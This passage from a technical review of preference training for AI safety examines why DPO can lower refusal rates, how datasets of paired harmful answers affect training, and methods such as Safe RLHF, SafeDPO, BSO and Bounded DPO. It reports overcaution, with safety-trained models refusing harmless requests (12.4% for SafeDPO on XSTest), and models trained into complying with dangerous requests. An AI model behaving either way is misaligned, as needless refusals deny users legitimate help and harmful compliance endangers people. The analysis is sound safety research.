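The researchers first kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, and refusal rates rose. Pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tended to have lower scores than pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals, so a developer could probably get much of the benefit by dropping pairs whose two responses have the same safety label. The CHES filter discarded 95% of the pairs. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when the researchers kept more. The filter also shortened training, since 5% of the training set is about 18 pairs, or less than one batch. Fewer updates could explain why refusal rates fell less, but not why they rose.

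Another change kept all the pairs and added a supervised term to the loss that rewards the model for raising the preferred response's own probability. This prevented the fall, but filtering raised refusal rates more.

The researchers also replaced the models' own samples with "gold" pairs from SORRY-Bench, where people have labelled responses from a range of models as refusals or non-refusals. For each request, they picked one refusal as the preferred response and one non-refusal as the rejected response. Training on these pairs with ordinary DPO caused no displacement. The preferred refusals became more likely, and the refusal rate did not collapse.

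This is good evidence that pairwise training can work for safety. The same loss had cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate by more than half, and no pair listed more than one harmful answer. The comparison is imperfect because the gold runs used a learning rate five times lower and responses from other models. But the filtered runs kept the original learning rate and the models' own samples, and their refusal rates didn't fall either. The contrast within each pair is the most likely reason both sets of runs avoided the drop.

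### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, proposed a different mechanism, the squeezing effect. The loss pushes against the rejected response and in favour of the preferred one. With a softmax output, the first push alone lowers the rejected response's logit and raises each other response's logit in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely response gains the most. The table shows the result of one such step, of size 1, when the rejected response is already rare.

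| Response | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely response | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Preferred response | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Another response | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Rejected response | 0.01 | 0.002 |

The rejected response's probability could fall by at most 0.01, but the preferred response's probability fell by 0.06. The effect is strongest when the rejected response is already unlikely, as it often is when people or another model wrote the pairs.

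Ren and Sutherland trained six models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on general preference data. For 500 prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of the paired responses, of rephrasings of them, and of unrelated text. All of these fell during DPO. To find what had gained probability, they took the model's most likely token at each position in each preferred response. The log-probability of the sequence formed by these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. The model would not necessarily generate that sequence, because it predicted each token from the preferred response's earlier tokens rather than from the sequence's own. But the rise shows that the model became more confident in the tokens it already ranked as most likely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) gives a similar account and links the effect to models that repeat the same phrases.

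One result from the same experiments supports the case for pairwise losses. Rephrasings of the rejected response lost probability faster than rephrasings of the preferred one, although training used neither set of rephrasings. If harmful answers behave the same way, making one explanation of how to pick a lock less likely would also make its paraphrases less likely.

Razin and colleagues argue that squeezing does not fully explain displacement. DPO pushes the preferred response up as well as pushing the rejected one down, and in a simple model the two pushes cancel for every response outside the pair, as they did in the example with separate logits. They prove that if the hidden embedding stays fixed and each response is one token, the preferred response's probability cannot fall. In longer responses the pushes cancel only partly, because they apply in different contexts once the two texts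 diverge. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the squeezing effect is more complicated in real training.

The refusal experiment also fits the embedding explanation better. Both models refused roughly three-quarters or more of the requests before training, so squeezing alone should have strengthened refusals, but compliance rose. Squeezing may partly explain why the gold pairs worked. A model that usually refuses gives another model's harmful answer a low probability, and lowering that probability further would shift probability to the refusal. On a request that the model usually answers, the same training would shift it to a harmful response.

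As a remedy, Ren and Sutherland trained the model to imitate both the preferred and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones were no longer rare. After four passes of DPO, the resulting model's answers beat the ordinary model's in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude. With safety data, however, this would mean first teaching the model to write harmful answers. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, instead attributes squeezing to the unregulated push against rejected responses that are already easy to tell apart from preferred ones. On that view, squeezing is not inherent to preference training.

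### Does the probability go to the most likely response?

In *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to prove where the lost probability goes. They first applied the earlier formula for responses that share parameters to the preferred response itself. The preferred response becomes less likely when the inner product of its gradient and the rejected response's gradient exceeds the squared length of its own gradient. This can happen only if the rejected response's gradient is longer.

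According to their second theorem, when the preferred response loses probability, most of it goes to the response that was already the most likely. This matches the squeezing effect, but it is better understood as a tendency than as a general rule. By the same formula, the most likely response gains only if its gradient overlaps more with the preferred response's gradient than with the rejected one's, which is not guaranteed.

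Jian and colleagues directly tested what happens to an unpaired output. They asked Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct for the product of 11 and 12 and sampled 500 responses. They used the five most likely correct responses as preferred and five incorrect ones as rejected, and left the model's most likely response out of both groups. During DPO, the preferred responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely, as intended, but the omitted response also became more likely.

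The preferred responses gained probability in this case, so no displacement had occurred. A developer who monitored only the paired responses would have seen a successful run. The evidence comes from only one arithmetic question and one very small model, but it shows that a rise in the preferred response's probability does not guarantee a fall in the probability of unpaired outputs.

The paper proposes stable preference optimization, which combines DPO with supervised fine-tuning and adds a penalty when the rejected response's gradient has a larger norm than the preferred one's. The penalty protects the preferred response, but it again depends only on the two responses in the pair.

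### Later evidence

The refusal results date from 2024, and their models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, but displacement remains a problem. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes DPO's tendency to drive the probabilities of both responses in a pair towards zero, and cites eleven earlier works on it. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) still calls displacement a "critical issue" and links it to pairs with similar responses.

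Newer work has changed the view of how much a fall in the preferred response's probability matters. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) measured the change for each token in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. After DPO, the log-probabilities of most tokens had changed by less than 2.5. But the largest fall within a response was typically around 10, which makes that token about 22,000 times less likely. A few such tokens can make a long response far less probable while the model's behaviour on the rest of it barely changes. Im and colleagues argue that this is why DPO can improve a model's answers even as the preferred responses become less likely. It also makes a fall in log-probability a poor indicator of safety problems, so developers need to measure refusals and harmful answers directly.

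Researchers also disagree about filtering. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) challenges the practice of discarding pairs that are difficult or cause displacement. Its method, MixDPO, keeps such pairs and uses a curriculum that accounts for each example's difficulty. With Llama-3-8B and UltraFeedback, it outperformed two modified DPO losses that aim to prevent displacement. That comparison concerns general alignment, not CHES filtering on refusals. The two positions could both be right, because a pair of good answers to a harmless question may be worth keeping even if a pair of refusals can do harm.

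There is also evidence that the push against rejected responses is useful. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separated DPO's upward push on chosen responses from its downward push on rejected ones. The downward push had no clear effect on the model's outputs for data like the training set, but later in training it did affect them for unfamiliar data. The paper suggests that this may help DPO generalise better than supervised fine-tuning. A developer who removed the downward push to avoid displacement might therefore lose some of that generalisation.

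It is uncertain how far the falls in refusal rates carry over to larger models. The larger Olmo 3 model's safety score barely changed, so a collapse is not inevitable. But few of its prompts concerned safety, and its pairs came from two very unequal models, whereas Razin and colleagues used two samples from the same model.

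## What if both responses in a pair are harmful?

In the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, training only on pairs of non-refusals also lowered refusal rates. When a request is dangerous, both non-refusals are often harmful. An annotator who compares two sets of lock-picking instructions can choose the vaguer one but cannot reject both, so DPO trains the model to favour the vaguer instructions.

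Suppose the pair in the four-response example now consists of the two harmful answers, A and B. Training raises the preferred answer's logit by 1 and lowers the other's by 1.

| Response | Start | If A is preferred | If B is preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Harmful A | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| Harmful B | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.68 |
| Harmless other | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

The combined probability of A and B rises from 0.80 to either 0.88 or 0.83, depending on which answer the annotator chooses, so the policy refuses less often in both cases. The training could still do some good if the preferred answer were much less dangerous than the alternative.

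### When people prefer the harmful answer

Many preference datasets record which response is more helpful, and on a dangerous request that may be the harmful one. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and mentions the legal risks, while the other answers the question fully and in a well-organized way. The full answer is more helpful but less safe than the refusal, so a helpfulness label trains the model to give the full answer.

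The choice of label has a large effect. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO on a safety dataset that has separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. On the 200 unsafe prompts in the XSTest benchmark, 14.5% of the model's responses were harmless after training on the helpfulness labels, compared with 81.5% after training on the harmlessness labels.

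The preferred answer is not always the safer one, even when the questions are legitimate and the judges are experts. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed 26,804 blind comparisons of medical answers from 13 language models, made by more than 700 clinicians. For 5,168 of these comparisons, they had usable harmlessness scores, from −2 to +2, that the same clinician had given both answers. The chosen answer scored lower than the other in only 4.0% of these votes, and the two scored the same in another 42.0%.

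Direct contradictions were therefore rare, and in just over half of the votes the clinician chose the safer answer. But when two answers are equally safe, the vote looks the same in the data whether both are fine or both are dangerous. Length, clarity and completeness also predicted the clinicians' choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness. On a scale where 0 means no predictive value, the first group scored 0.588 and the second 0.551. Together they reached only 0.731, so the groups overlap a good deal.

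The most preferred model in the study, GPT-OSS-120B, received a negative harmlessness score in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 7.2% for the runner-up, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Elhassan and colleagues warn against treating these figures as a safety ranking, because the models did not all answer the same questions. Comparisons within each vote are better evidence, but they probably still understate the problem for dangerous requests, because a good answer to a patient's question is usually both helpful and safe.

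### How many pairs contain two harmful answers?

PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset from Peking University (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), labels each response for safety, so pairs in which both responses are harmful can be counted. It contains 265,000 labelled prompt-response combinations and 166,800 comparisons, many of which record helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The labels also cover 19 categories of harm, such as cybercrime and human trafficking, and three levels of severity.

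*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports using GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each response was safe in 43,452 pairs from this dataset and 49,388 from HH-RLHF, an older dataset from Anthropic. The paper gives the shares of unsafe preferred responses, safe rejected responses, and pairs with a safe response preferred to an unsafe one. The rest of the breakdown follows by subtraction.

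| Dataset | Both safe | One safe, one harmful | Both harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 1.8% | 16.3% | 81.9% |
| HH-RLHF | 85.4% | 9.8% | 4.8% |

In about four in five PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, both responses were harmful. In one pair, the user wants to hide a licence plate to steal petrol, and the preferred response discusses putting the plate in the trunk. The share is high partly because the team had language models write most of the prompts to elicit specific kinds of harm, and took the responses from models that had been trained to follow instructions but were not finished chat models.

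These figures are approximate because a different judge would label some responses differently. However, *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) gives a similar figure for mixed pairs, which have one safe and one harmful response. It counts 51,166 of them among more than 300,000 pairs in an earlier release, or at most 17%. The researchers' safety reward model performed worse when they also trained it on pairs of two safe or two harmful responses. They read some of these pairs and saw little difference in safety between the responses.

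### Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues used safety labels to teach the model the boundary between safe and harmful responses. Their annotators first labelled each response on its own, and called it safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They then ranked the two responses for helpfulness and, separately, for harmlessness. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and the labels.

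The cost model gives each response a score C, which should be positive for harmful responses and negative for safe ones. If response a is more harmful than response b, the loss is

loss = −log σ(C(a) − C(b)) − log σ(s(a) · C(a)) − log σ(s(b) · C(b))

where s is +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled safe. The difference C(a) − C(b) is the usual comparison. Each of the other terms depends on one response alone, and together they make zero the boundary between safe and harmful. Dai and colleagues interpret them as comparisons with an imaginary response that lies exactly on the boundary.

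If the cost model scores two explanations of lock-picking, both labelled harmful, at 2 and 1, the comparison term adds 0.31 to the loss. Scores of −1 and −2 would add the same 0.31, even though negative scores mean that both answers are safe. The label terms add 0.44 in the first case and 3.44 in the second. A pair of harmful answers therefore trains the cost model to classify both as harmful and to identify which is worse.

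Reinforcement learning then maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. The algorithm multiplies the cost by a weight that grows while the average cost is above the limit and shrinks once it falls below. Like a reward model, the cost model can penalise harmful answers that appear in no pair, as long as it scores them as harmful. Dai and colleagues wanted to limit the cost of every response but found this impractical, so they limited the average instead. The policy can therefore still produce some harmful responses if its other responses have low enough costs.

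Ji and colleagues compared Safe RLHF with ordinary RLHF trained on a single overall preference. For each of three models, they measured how often the trained version beat the original on harmlessness. Safe RLHF had the higher win rate on all three, with 94.0% against 88.6% for the model based on Llama 2, but only 86.5% against 86.1% for the one based on the first Llama. The two methods used different algorithms as well as different labels, so the gain may not come from the labels alone.

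### Can comparisons outweigh the safety label?

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) that the comparisons can outweigh the labels in this loss. A prompt with k responses has k labels but k(k − 1)/2 possible comparisons, so the number of comparisons per label grows with k.

Their counterexample has two safe responses, a and b, and annotators always judge a to be slightly more harmful. The calculation holds C(b) at −0.9 and assumes N comparisons and K labels for a. The part of the loss that depends on C(a) is then

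−N log σ(C(a) + 0.9) − K log σ(−C(a))

The comparisons push C(a) up, away from C(b), and the labels push it below zero. The two forces balance when

N / K = σ(C(a)) · (1 + exp(C(a) + 0.9))

At C(a) = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.525 × 3.72, or about 1.95. Five responses allow ten comparisons, or two per label. The best score for a is therefore just above 0.1, and the cost model classifies a safe response as harmful.

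The counterexample's arithmetic is correct, but its assumptions don't match the loss that Dai and colleagues published. That loss includes both responses' labels with every comparison, so a has one label term per comparison. With N/K equal to 1, the best value of C(a) is about −0.45, which is on the safe side. It would be positive only if C(b) were positive too. The result also depends on holding C(b) fixed. If training can move both scores, it can satisfy both the labels and the comparisons by making both scores very negative, with C(b) the lower. In a real network, shared parameters might still bring the terms into conflict, but the counterexample does not prove that they must.

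Pandit and colleagues took 1,000 responses from the Safe RLHF model. Safe RLHF's cost model rated only 94 of them safe. They also trained a classifier on 2,500 responses with safety labels and no comparisons. This classifier rated 786 of the 1,000 safe, and human experts agreed on 714 of those. The cost model had therefore flagged hundreds of harmless responses.

In one such mistake, a novelist asked how a character could pick a lock. The response said that this was unrealistic without a lockpick and suggested calling a locksmith, but the cost model scored it as unsafe. Pandit and colleagues attribute such errors to trigger words, so the comparison term may not be the cause.

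In a final test on 1,172 prompts, human judges found their policy's response less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 677 comparisons and more harmful in 455. The new policy also penalised cost differently, and the researchers acknowledge that they have not yet separated the two effects.

### How SafeDPO changes the pairs

Safe RLHF requires two extra models and a reinforcement learning stage. SafeDPO uses the same safety labels but keeps DPO's simple training. Its derivation starts from a penalised reward, which equals the ordinary reward for a safe response and minus infinity for a harmful one.

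In DPO's formula for the best policy, harmful responses with a reward of minus infinity have zero probability, so the best policy never produces them. The proof assumes only that the reference model assigns safe responses some minimum probability and that rewards are bounded.

Under the penalised reward, any safe response beats any harmful one. Kim and colleagues therefore edit a dataset of helpfulness preferences before training:

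- If the preferred response is safe, they keep the pair as it is.
- If the preferred response is harmful and the rejected one is safe, they swap the two.
- If both responses are harmful, they drop the pair.

The method drops pairs in which both responses are harmful because the ideal policy gives both a probability of zero. The penalised reward could not rank them anyway, since both rewards are minus infinity and their difference is undefined.

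SafeDPO also adds a safety margin Δ, which is a fixed number and separate from the margin m defined earlier. For a mixed pair, the loss becomes

loss = −log σ(βm − Δ)

while a pair of two safe responses keeps the ordinary DPO loss. The gradient still points in the same direction, but its weight changes from σ(−βm) to σ(Δ − βm). With Δ at 10, a mixed pair starts with a weight of almost 1 instead of 0.5. When βm reaches 5, its weight is still above 0.99, whereas in ordinary DPO it would have fallen below 0.01. Kim and colleagues prove that adding Δ does not change the ideal policy. For a mixed pair, that policy already requires an infinite gap.

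The guarantee of zero probability holds for this ideal policy, but not for a model trained on a finite set of pairs. As in ordinary DPO, training does not directly penalise a harmful answer that appears in none of the remaining pairs.

### Results for SafeDPO

Kim and colleagues trained on about 27,000 pairs from a smaller version of PKU-SafeRLHF and tested on about 3,000. An existing cost model rated roughly 97% of SafeDPO's responses harmless, and GPT-4 rated all of them harmless. Across models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, the cost model rated between 95.5% and 97.9% of responses harmless.

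The XSTest results also show what the safety costs. GPT-5.1 judged the responses.

| Training | Harmless responses to unsafe prompts | Refusals of safe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness labels | 14.5% | 0% |
| The same, keeping only pairs with a safe preferred response | 26.5% | 0.4% |
| DPO on harmlessness labels | 81.5% | 4% |
| Safe RLHF | 84.5% | 3.2% |
| SafeDPO | 100% | 12.4% |

Removing every pair with a harmful preferred response helped surprisingly little. That filter also discards the mixed pairs, in which a harmful response was preferred to a safe one. SafeDPO swaps the labels in these pairs, which teaches the model to prefer a safe response to a more helpful but harmful one. DPO on harmlessness labels also includes such pairs with the safe response preferred, which probably explains most of its improvement.

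It is less clear how much SafeDPO gains from dropping pairs of harmful answers. DPO on harmlessness labels keeps them and was less safe, but the two methods also differ in the safety margin and in how they rank two safe responses. SafeDPO was already very safe with the margin Δ set to zero, so the margin is not the main reason for its safety. A run that swapped mixed pairs but kept the harmful pairs would settle the question, but Kim and colleagues do not report one.

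People also rated the responses to 100 test questions. SafeDPO scored 0.943 for safety and Safe RLHF scored 0.932, compared with 0.43 for the starting model. Both safety-trained models scored about 0.50 for helpfulness, compared with 0.868 for the starting model. But GPT-4 had rated SafeDPO the most helpful of all the methods. Kim and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 rates answers as more helpful because they are safer, so automated ratings may understate the loss of helpfulness.

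Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) found a similar trade-off in an outside test. In *Suan*, they trained eight families of open models on PKU-SafeRLHF and attacked them with four sets of harmful prompts. Models trained with DPO and SafeDPO were among the safest, but they also refused more harmless requests and gave worse answers. In Gemma-2, both methods made the preferred responses much less likely, so editing the pairs did not prevent likelihood displacement. Cherednichenko and Klypa tuned the settings of their own competing method but ran the others with published defaults, which may exaggerate the differences in their favour.

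### Deriving the same loss from ratios

SafeDPO introduces Δ as a practical addition. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, derive it from a finite penalty on harmful responses. They subtract C · h(y) from the reward, where h is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a safe one, and C is now the size of the penalty. For any two responses, the best policy then satisfies

π(y⁺) / π(y⁻) = [π_ref(y⁺) / π_ref(y⁻)] · [p / (1 − p)]^(1/β) · exp(−C · (h⁺ − h⁻) / β)

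where p is the probability that people find y⁺ more helpful than y⁻. The policy's preference between two responses thus combines the reference model's preference, the human preference for helpfulness and a correction for safety. Rearranging the equation gives

(1 − p) / p = exp(−βm − C · (h⁺ − h⁻))

The left side comes from the data and the right side from the model, so training can aim to make the two match. BSO measures the mismatch with a Bregman divergence, a family of distance-like functions. The logistic member of the family gives the loss

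loss = −log σ(βm + C · (h⁺ − h⁻))

When the preferred response is safe and the rejected one is harmful, h⁺ − h⁻ is −1 and the loss is −log σ(βm − C). This is SafeDPO's loss with Δ equal to C, so the safety margin can be understood as the penalty for a harmful response.

The formula also shows why the pairs still need swapping. If the more helpful response is harmful and the other is safe, the loss is −log σ(βm + C). With C at 10, the pair starts with a weight of about 0.00005, so it barely affects the model, and what little effect it has favours the harmful response. After the swap, the same pair pushes the model strongly towards the safe response. Nguyen and colleagues therefore keep both the swap and the drop, on the grounds that they imitate a very large C without the unstable gradients it would cause.

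BSO's practical gain comes from using a different divergence. In SafeDPO, the weight on a pair can never exceed 1, whereas BSO's preferred version gives larger weights to mixed pairs that the model still gets wrong. This version had better automated scores than SafeDPO for both helpfulness and harmlessness on models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. However, it is sensitive to its settings. On the smaller model, harmlessness dropped when C reached 40, and both scores collapsed when the extra weighting was too strong.

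The proof that BSO's loss recovers the ideal safe policy assumes that the model can represent that policy and that the data distribution covers every possible pair of responses. No real dataset meets the second condition. Like SafeDPO, BSO describes the right policy for all harmful responses but trains on only some of them.

### Different margins for different harms

A single safety margin also treats every kind of harm alike. Yang, Nian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cat-DPO* that such training produces models that look safe on average but remain less safe in a few categories. If a model gave harmless responses 99% of the time in nine equally common categories and 70% of the time in a tenth, its average would still be 96.1%, close to SafeDPO's score. Cat-DPO gives each category its own margin, which adapts during training. This can strengthen training on the weak category, but only through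 the pairs the dataset has for it.

### The cost of dropping pairs

Dropping pairs in which both answers are harmful stops the model from being rewarded for the lesser harm, but it also discards two outputs already labelled harmful. Applying SafeDPO's rules to the 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, with GPT-4o-mini's labels, would remove about 35,600 pairs, containing some 71,000 harmful responses. A discarded response that appears in no mixed pair (one safe answer and one harmful) becomes an unpaired harmful output.

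The dropped pairs also contain information about severity. A model that sometimes complies with dangerous requests does less damage if it gives vague advice than if it gives precise instructions. SafeDPO learns nothing from comparing the two. Safe RLHF keeps this information because its cost model learns from both labels and from the ranking.

So far, tests have not shown that discarding this data makes models less safe. SafeDPO was as safe as Safe RLHF in the human ratings and safer on XSTest. The remaining mixed pairs may be enough for the model to generalise to the discarded answers. But these tests sampled only one or two responses per prompt, so they would easily miss a harmful answer that the model gives once in a thousand attempts.

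Labelling mistakes are another risk. If a classifier wrongly labels one of two harmful answers as safe, SafeDPO treats the pair as mixed. It then trains the model to give the mislabelled answer, and the safety margin strengthens this effect. In a test by Ji and colleagues, the moderation model Llama Guard missed 41% of harmful responses and its successor missed 13%. Their own classifier missed 6%, though it had the advantage of training on labels from the same dataset.

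Developers can still train on the harmful answers. Kim and colleagues point out that a refusal is always available as a safe response, so one could replace the unusable pair with two new ones, each matching one of the harmful answers with a refusal. Developers could also penalise each harmful answer by itself, which requires a different loss.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a recipe that pairs safe responses with harmful ones for harmful prompts. The team obtains the harmful responses partly by using jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. For harmless prompts, the recipe prefers a useful answer to a needless refusal. These pairs matter because a dataset in which refusals are always preferred could increase over-refusal, which was already SafeDPO's main weakness.

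## Can the loss be changed to fix each response's own probability?

SafeDPO and BSO change which pairs a model learns from and how strongly, but their losses still depend on the policy only through the margin, so they don't fix the probability of either response. Other researchers have kept the pairs and changed the loss so that it also depends on how likely each response is.

### Holding up the preferred response

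The simplest change adds the loss from supervised fine-tuning to the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ(βm) − α log π(y⁺ | x)

The second term falls only when the preferred response itself becomes more likely. It stopped refusals from collapsing in the experiment by Razin and colleagues. If each response has its own logit, the term also lowers the logit of every other response, in proportion to that response's current probability. It therefore lowers the logit of an unpaired harmful output such as B, but it lowers the logits of equally likely harmless answers by the same amount.

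Cho, Oh and colleagues argue in *Rethinking DPO* (2025) that α is difficult to set. The upward push on the preferred response has strength β · σ(−βm) + α. With the common settings β = 0.1 and α = 1, the supervised term, α, is at least ten times as large as the DPO term, β · σ(−βm), and its share grows as the margin m widens. When Cho and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model for 100 passes over 1% of a general preference dataset, the combined loss pushed the preferred responses' probability towards 100% and moved the policy far from the reference model. Their plots of the loss suggest that α = 0.1 would be too weak to correct DPO's behaviour.

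In 2024, Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive, which adds a penalty only when the preferred response has become less likely than it was under the reference model:

loss = −log σ( βm − λβ · max(0, log π_ref(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁺ | x)) )

Suppose one policy leaves the preferred response's log-probability unchanged and lowers the rejected response's by 4, while another lowers the preferred response's by 2 and the rejected response's by 6. Both have a margin of 4, so both have a DPO loss of 0.51 when β is 0.1. With the same β and λ at 5, the DPO-Positive loss is 0.51 for the first policy and 1.04 for the second.

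This discourages the preferred response's probability from falling but doesn't limit how probable the unpaired responses can become. In the four-response example, the refusal could stay at 0.10 while A fell almost to zero. The penalty would then be zero and the loss close to its minimum, even if B had nearly all of the remaining 0.90. Cho and colleagues saw a mild version of this in a toy problem with four prompts and four responses each. DPO and DPO-Positive both failed to suppress some unpaired responses, while DPO with a supervised term suppressed them.

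DPO-Positive has had modest results on ordinary tasks unrelated to safety. In *PVminerLLM2* (2026), the task was to extract structured information from what patients say, and the two responses in each preference pair were nearly identical. DPO-Positive scored 72.4, compared with 70.2 for DPO and 81.4 for the paper's own method. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), DPO-Positive beat DPO by 3.9 percentage points on school mathematics problems, but the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for 19 comparisons.

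Keeping the preferred response's probability steady does not guarantee that the model's other behaviour will be steady. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on financial documents, using a length-normalised DPO loss with a supervised term. Across eight runs, the preferred responses' probabilities hardly changed. At least 96% of the margin came from lowering the probabilities of the rejected responses, which became about a million times less likely per token.

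Yuan then tested the model on a task that appeared in none of the pairs, which required assigning each query one of five labels. Accuracy fell from 93.8% to 63.6%. Partway through training, the model often invented labels, such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2. On another task without training pairs, accuracy barely changed. Yuan did not repeat the training without the supervised term, so the experiment does not establish which part of the loss caused these errors.

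### Limiting the push on the rejected response

Cho and colleagues propose a different solution, Bounded DPO. They replace the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture of its current and original values:

loss = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π_mix(y⁻ | x)] − β log [π_ref(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)] )

π_mix(y⁻ | x) = λ · π(y⁻ | x) + (1 − λ) · π_ref(y⁻ | x)

With λ at 0.5, the value Cho and colleagues recommend, the mixture cannot fall below half of the rejected response's original probability. In the four-response example, A starts at 0.50, so removing it completely would only reduce the mixture to 0.25. That would lower the loss by as much as doubling the refusal's probability from 0.10 to 0.20. Any further reduction in the loss has to come from raising the refusal's probability. For a single pair, Cho and colleagues prove that the loss reaches its minimum only when the preferred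 response has probability 1.

Bounded DPO therefore assigns different losses to the two earlier policies that DPO treats as equal. With β at 0.5, the bounded loss is 0.29 for the policy that gives the refusal a probability of 0.64 and A a probability of 0.20, and 0.82 for the policy that gives them 0.032 and 0.01.

Cho and colleagues also prove that the preferred response keeps at least 1 − λ of its original probability if the loss never rises during training. The expression inside σ starts at zero and, if the loss never rises, stays at zero or above. The preferred response can therefore shrink by no more than the mixture does, and the mixture cannot shrink below 1 − λ of its original value. With λ at 0.5, the refusal's probability can still fall from 0.10 to 0.05. The proof also covers only one pair, whereas in a real run the loss on one pair can rise while the model learns from others.

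In the run with 100 passes, Cho and colleagues tracked the combined probability of the two responses in each pair. It declined steadily under DPO and stayed high under Bounded DPO. Any probability the pair loses must go to other responses. The combined probability shows this shift more directly than the preferred response's probability alone, which could fall just because the rejected response gained.

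But it doesn't show which responses gained probability, and the amount gained may be tiny. Long responses are so unlikely to begin with that even if the probability of both responses in a pair fell to zero, the others would gain almost nothing. Cho and colleagues suggest that similar responses probably decline along with the pair, which would make the total gain larger, but they did not measure this.

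With separate logits, Bounded DPO lowers B's logit, which DPO does not change. B's probability still rises in the first training step of the four-response example, but less than half as fast as under DPO. As with the supervised term, the decrease in B's logit depends on B's probability and not on whether B is harmful.

On a test of instruction following, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 74.3 after Bounded DPO, 73.5 after DPO with a supervised term and 72.7 after DPO. Cho and colleagues ran each configuration once and did not test safety.

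Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, weaken the push only on rejected responses that are already unlikely. They multiply the rejected response's log-ratio (the change in its log-probability since the start of training) by a gate

g = σ(50 · (s − 0.10))

where s is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. If s is 0.2, the gate is 0.99 and training proceeds almost as usual. If s is 0.02, the gate is about 0.02 and the push nearly disappears.

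They trained a model with 410 million parameters on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data and measured the changes in log-probability. Cal-DPO, in the third row, adds a term that holds each response's reward near a fixed target.

| Training | Preferred responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| IPO | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO | +1.17 | −1.42 |

DPO moved probability from these responses to outputs the model already favoured, as the squeezing effect predicts. Ren and Sutherland's remedy, which first trains the model to imitate both responses in each pair, did not help here because the preferred responses still fell by 12.20.

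Mouiche and Bahi treat a small change in unrelated responses as a sign of healthy training. That makes sense for general ability, but a loss that preserves unrelated responses also preserves the reference model's harmful ones.

### Why the level is missing from DPO

The original derivation of DPO starts from an objective with a KL penalty that covers every possible response. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* proves that the same loss follows from an objective whose penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. Under that second objective, the best policy makes both responses in a pair at most 37% as likely as they were, provided some response outside the data has at least as high a reward. This condition is easy to meet because the data contains only two responses per prompt. Likelihood displacement is therefore the correct solution to an objective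 that yields the DPO loss.

The paper's own loss, SquaredPO, replaces the KL penalty with one that does not have this property. In effect, it divides β by the ratio π / π_ref for each response, so the restraint on a response grows as its probability falls. In tests with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on summaries of Reddit posts, preferred responses still became less likely, but less so than under DPO. After four passes over the data, the DPO model's summaries beat the original model's in 34.7% of comparisons, while SquaredPO's won 51.0%. However, SquaredPO is computed only from the two responses in each pair.

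Guo and colleagues instead try to restore the part of the penalty that covers all the other responses. Their method is called proximalized preference optimization, or PRO. It rests on a way of splitting the DPO loss in two, which for one pair is a simple identity:

−log σ(βm) = −βm/2 + T(βm), where T(z) = −½ log σ(z) − ½ log σ(−z)

The first part, which Guo and colleagues call the optimizer, uses the label and falls at a constant rate as the margin in favour of the preferred response grows. The second part, the regularizer, does not depend on the label, because T has the same value for z and −z. It is lowest when the margin is zero, so it penalises any change in the ratio between the two responses' probabilities. If βm is 2, for example, the optimizer is −1 and the regularizer is 1.13, which add up to the DPO loss of 0.13.

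For a full distribution of responses, Guo and colleagues prove that the DPO loss has the same gradient as

−β · E[s(y) log π(y | x)] + ½ · E[T(r(y₁) − r(y₂))]

where r(y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]. The score s(y) is the average chance that people prefer y to another response, minus one half. The second average runs over all pairs of responses, including ones that nobody has compared. In this complete form, the regularizer is at its minimum only when the policy equals the reference model.

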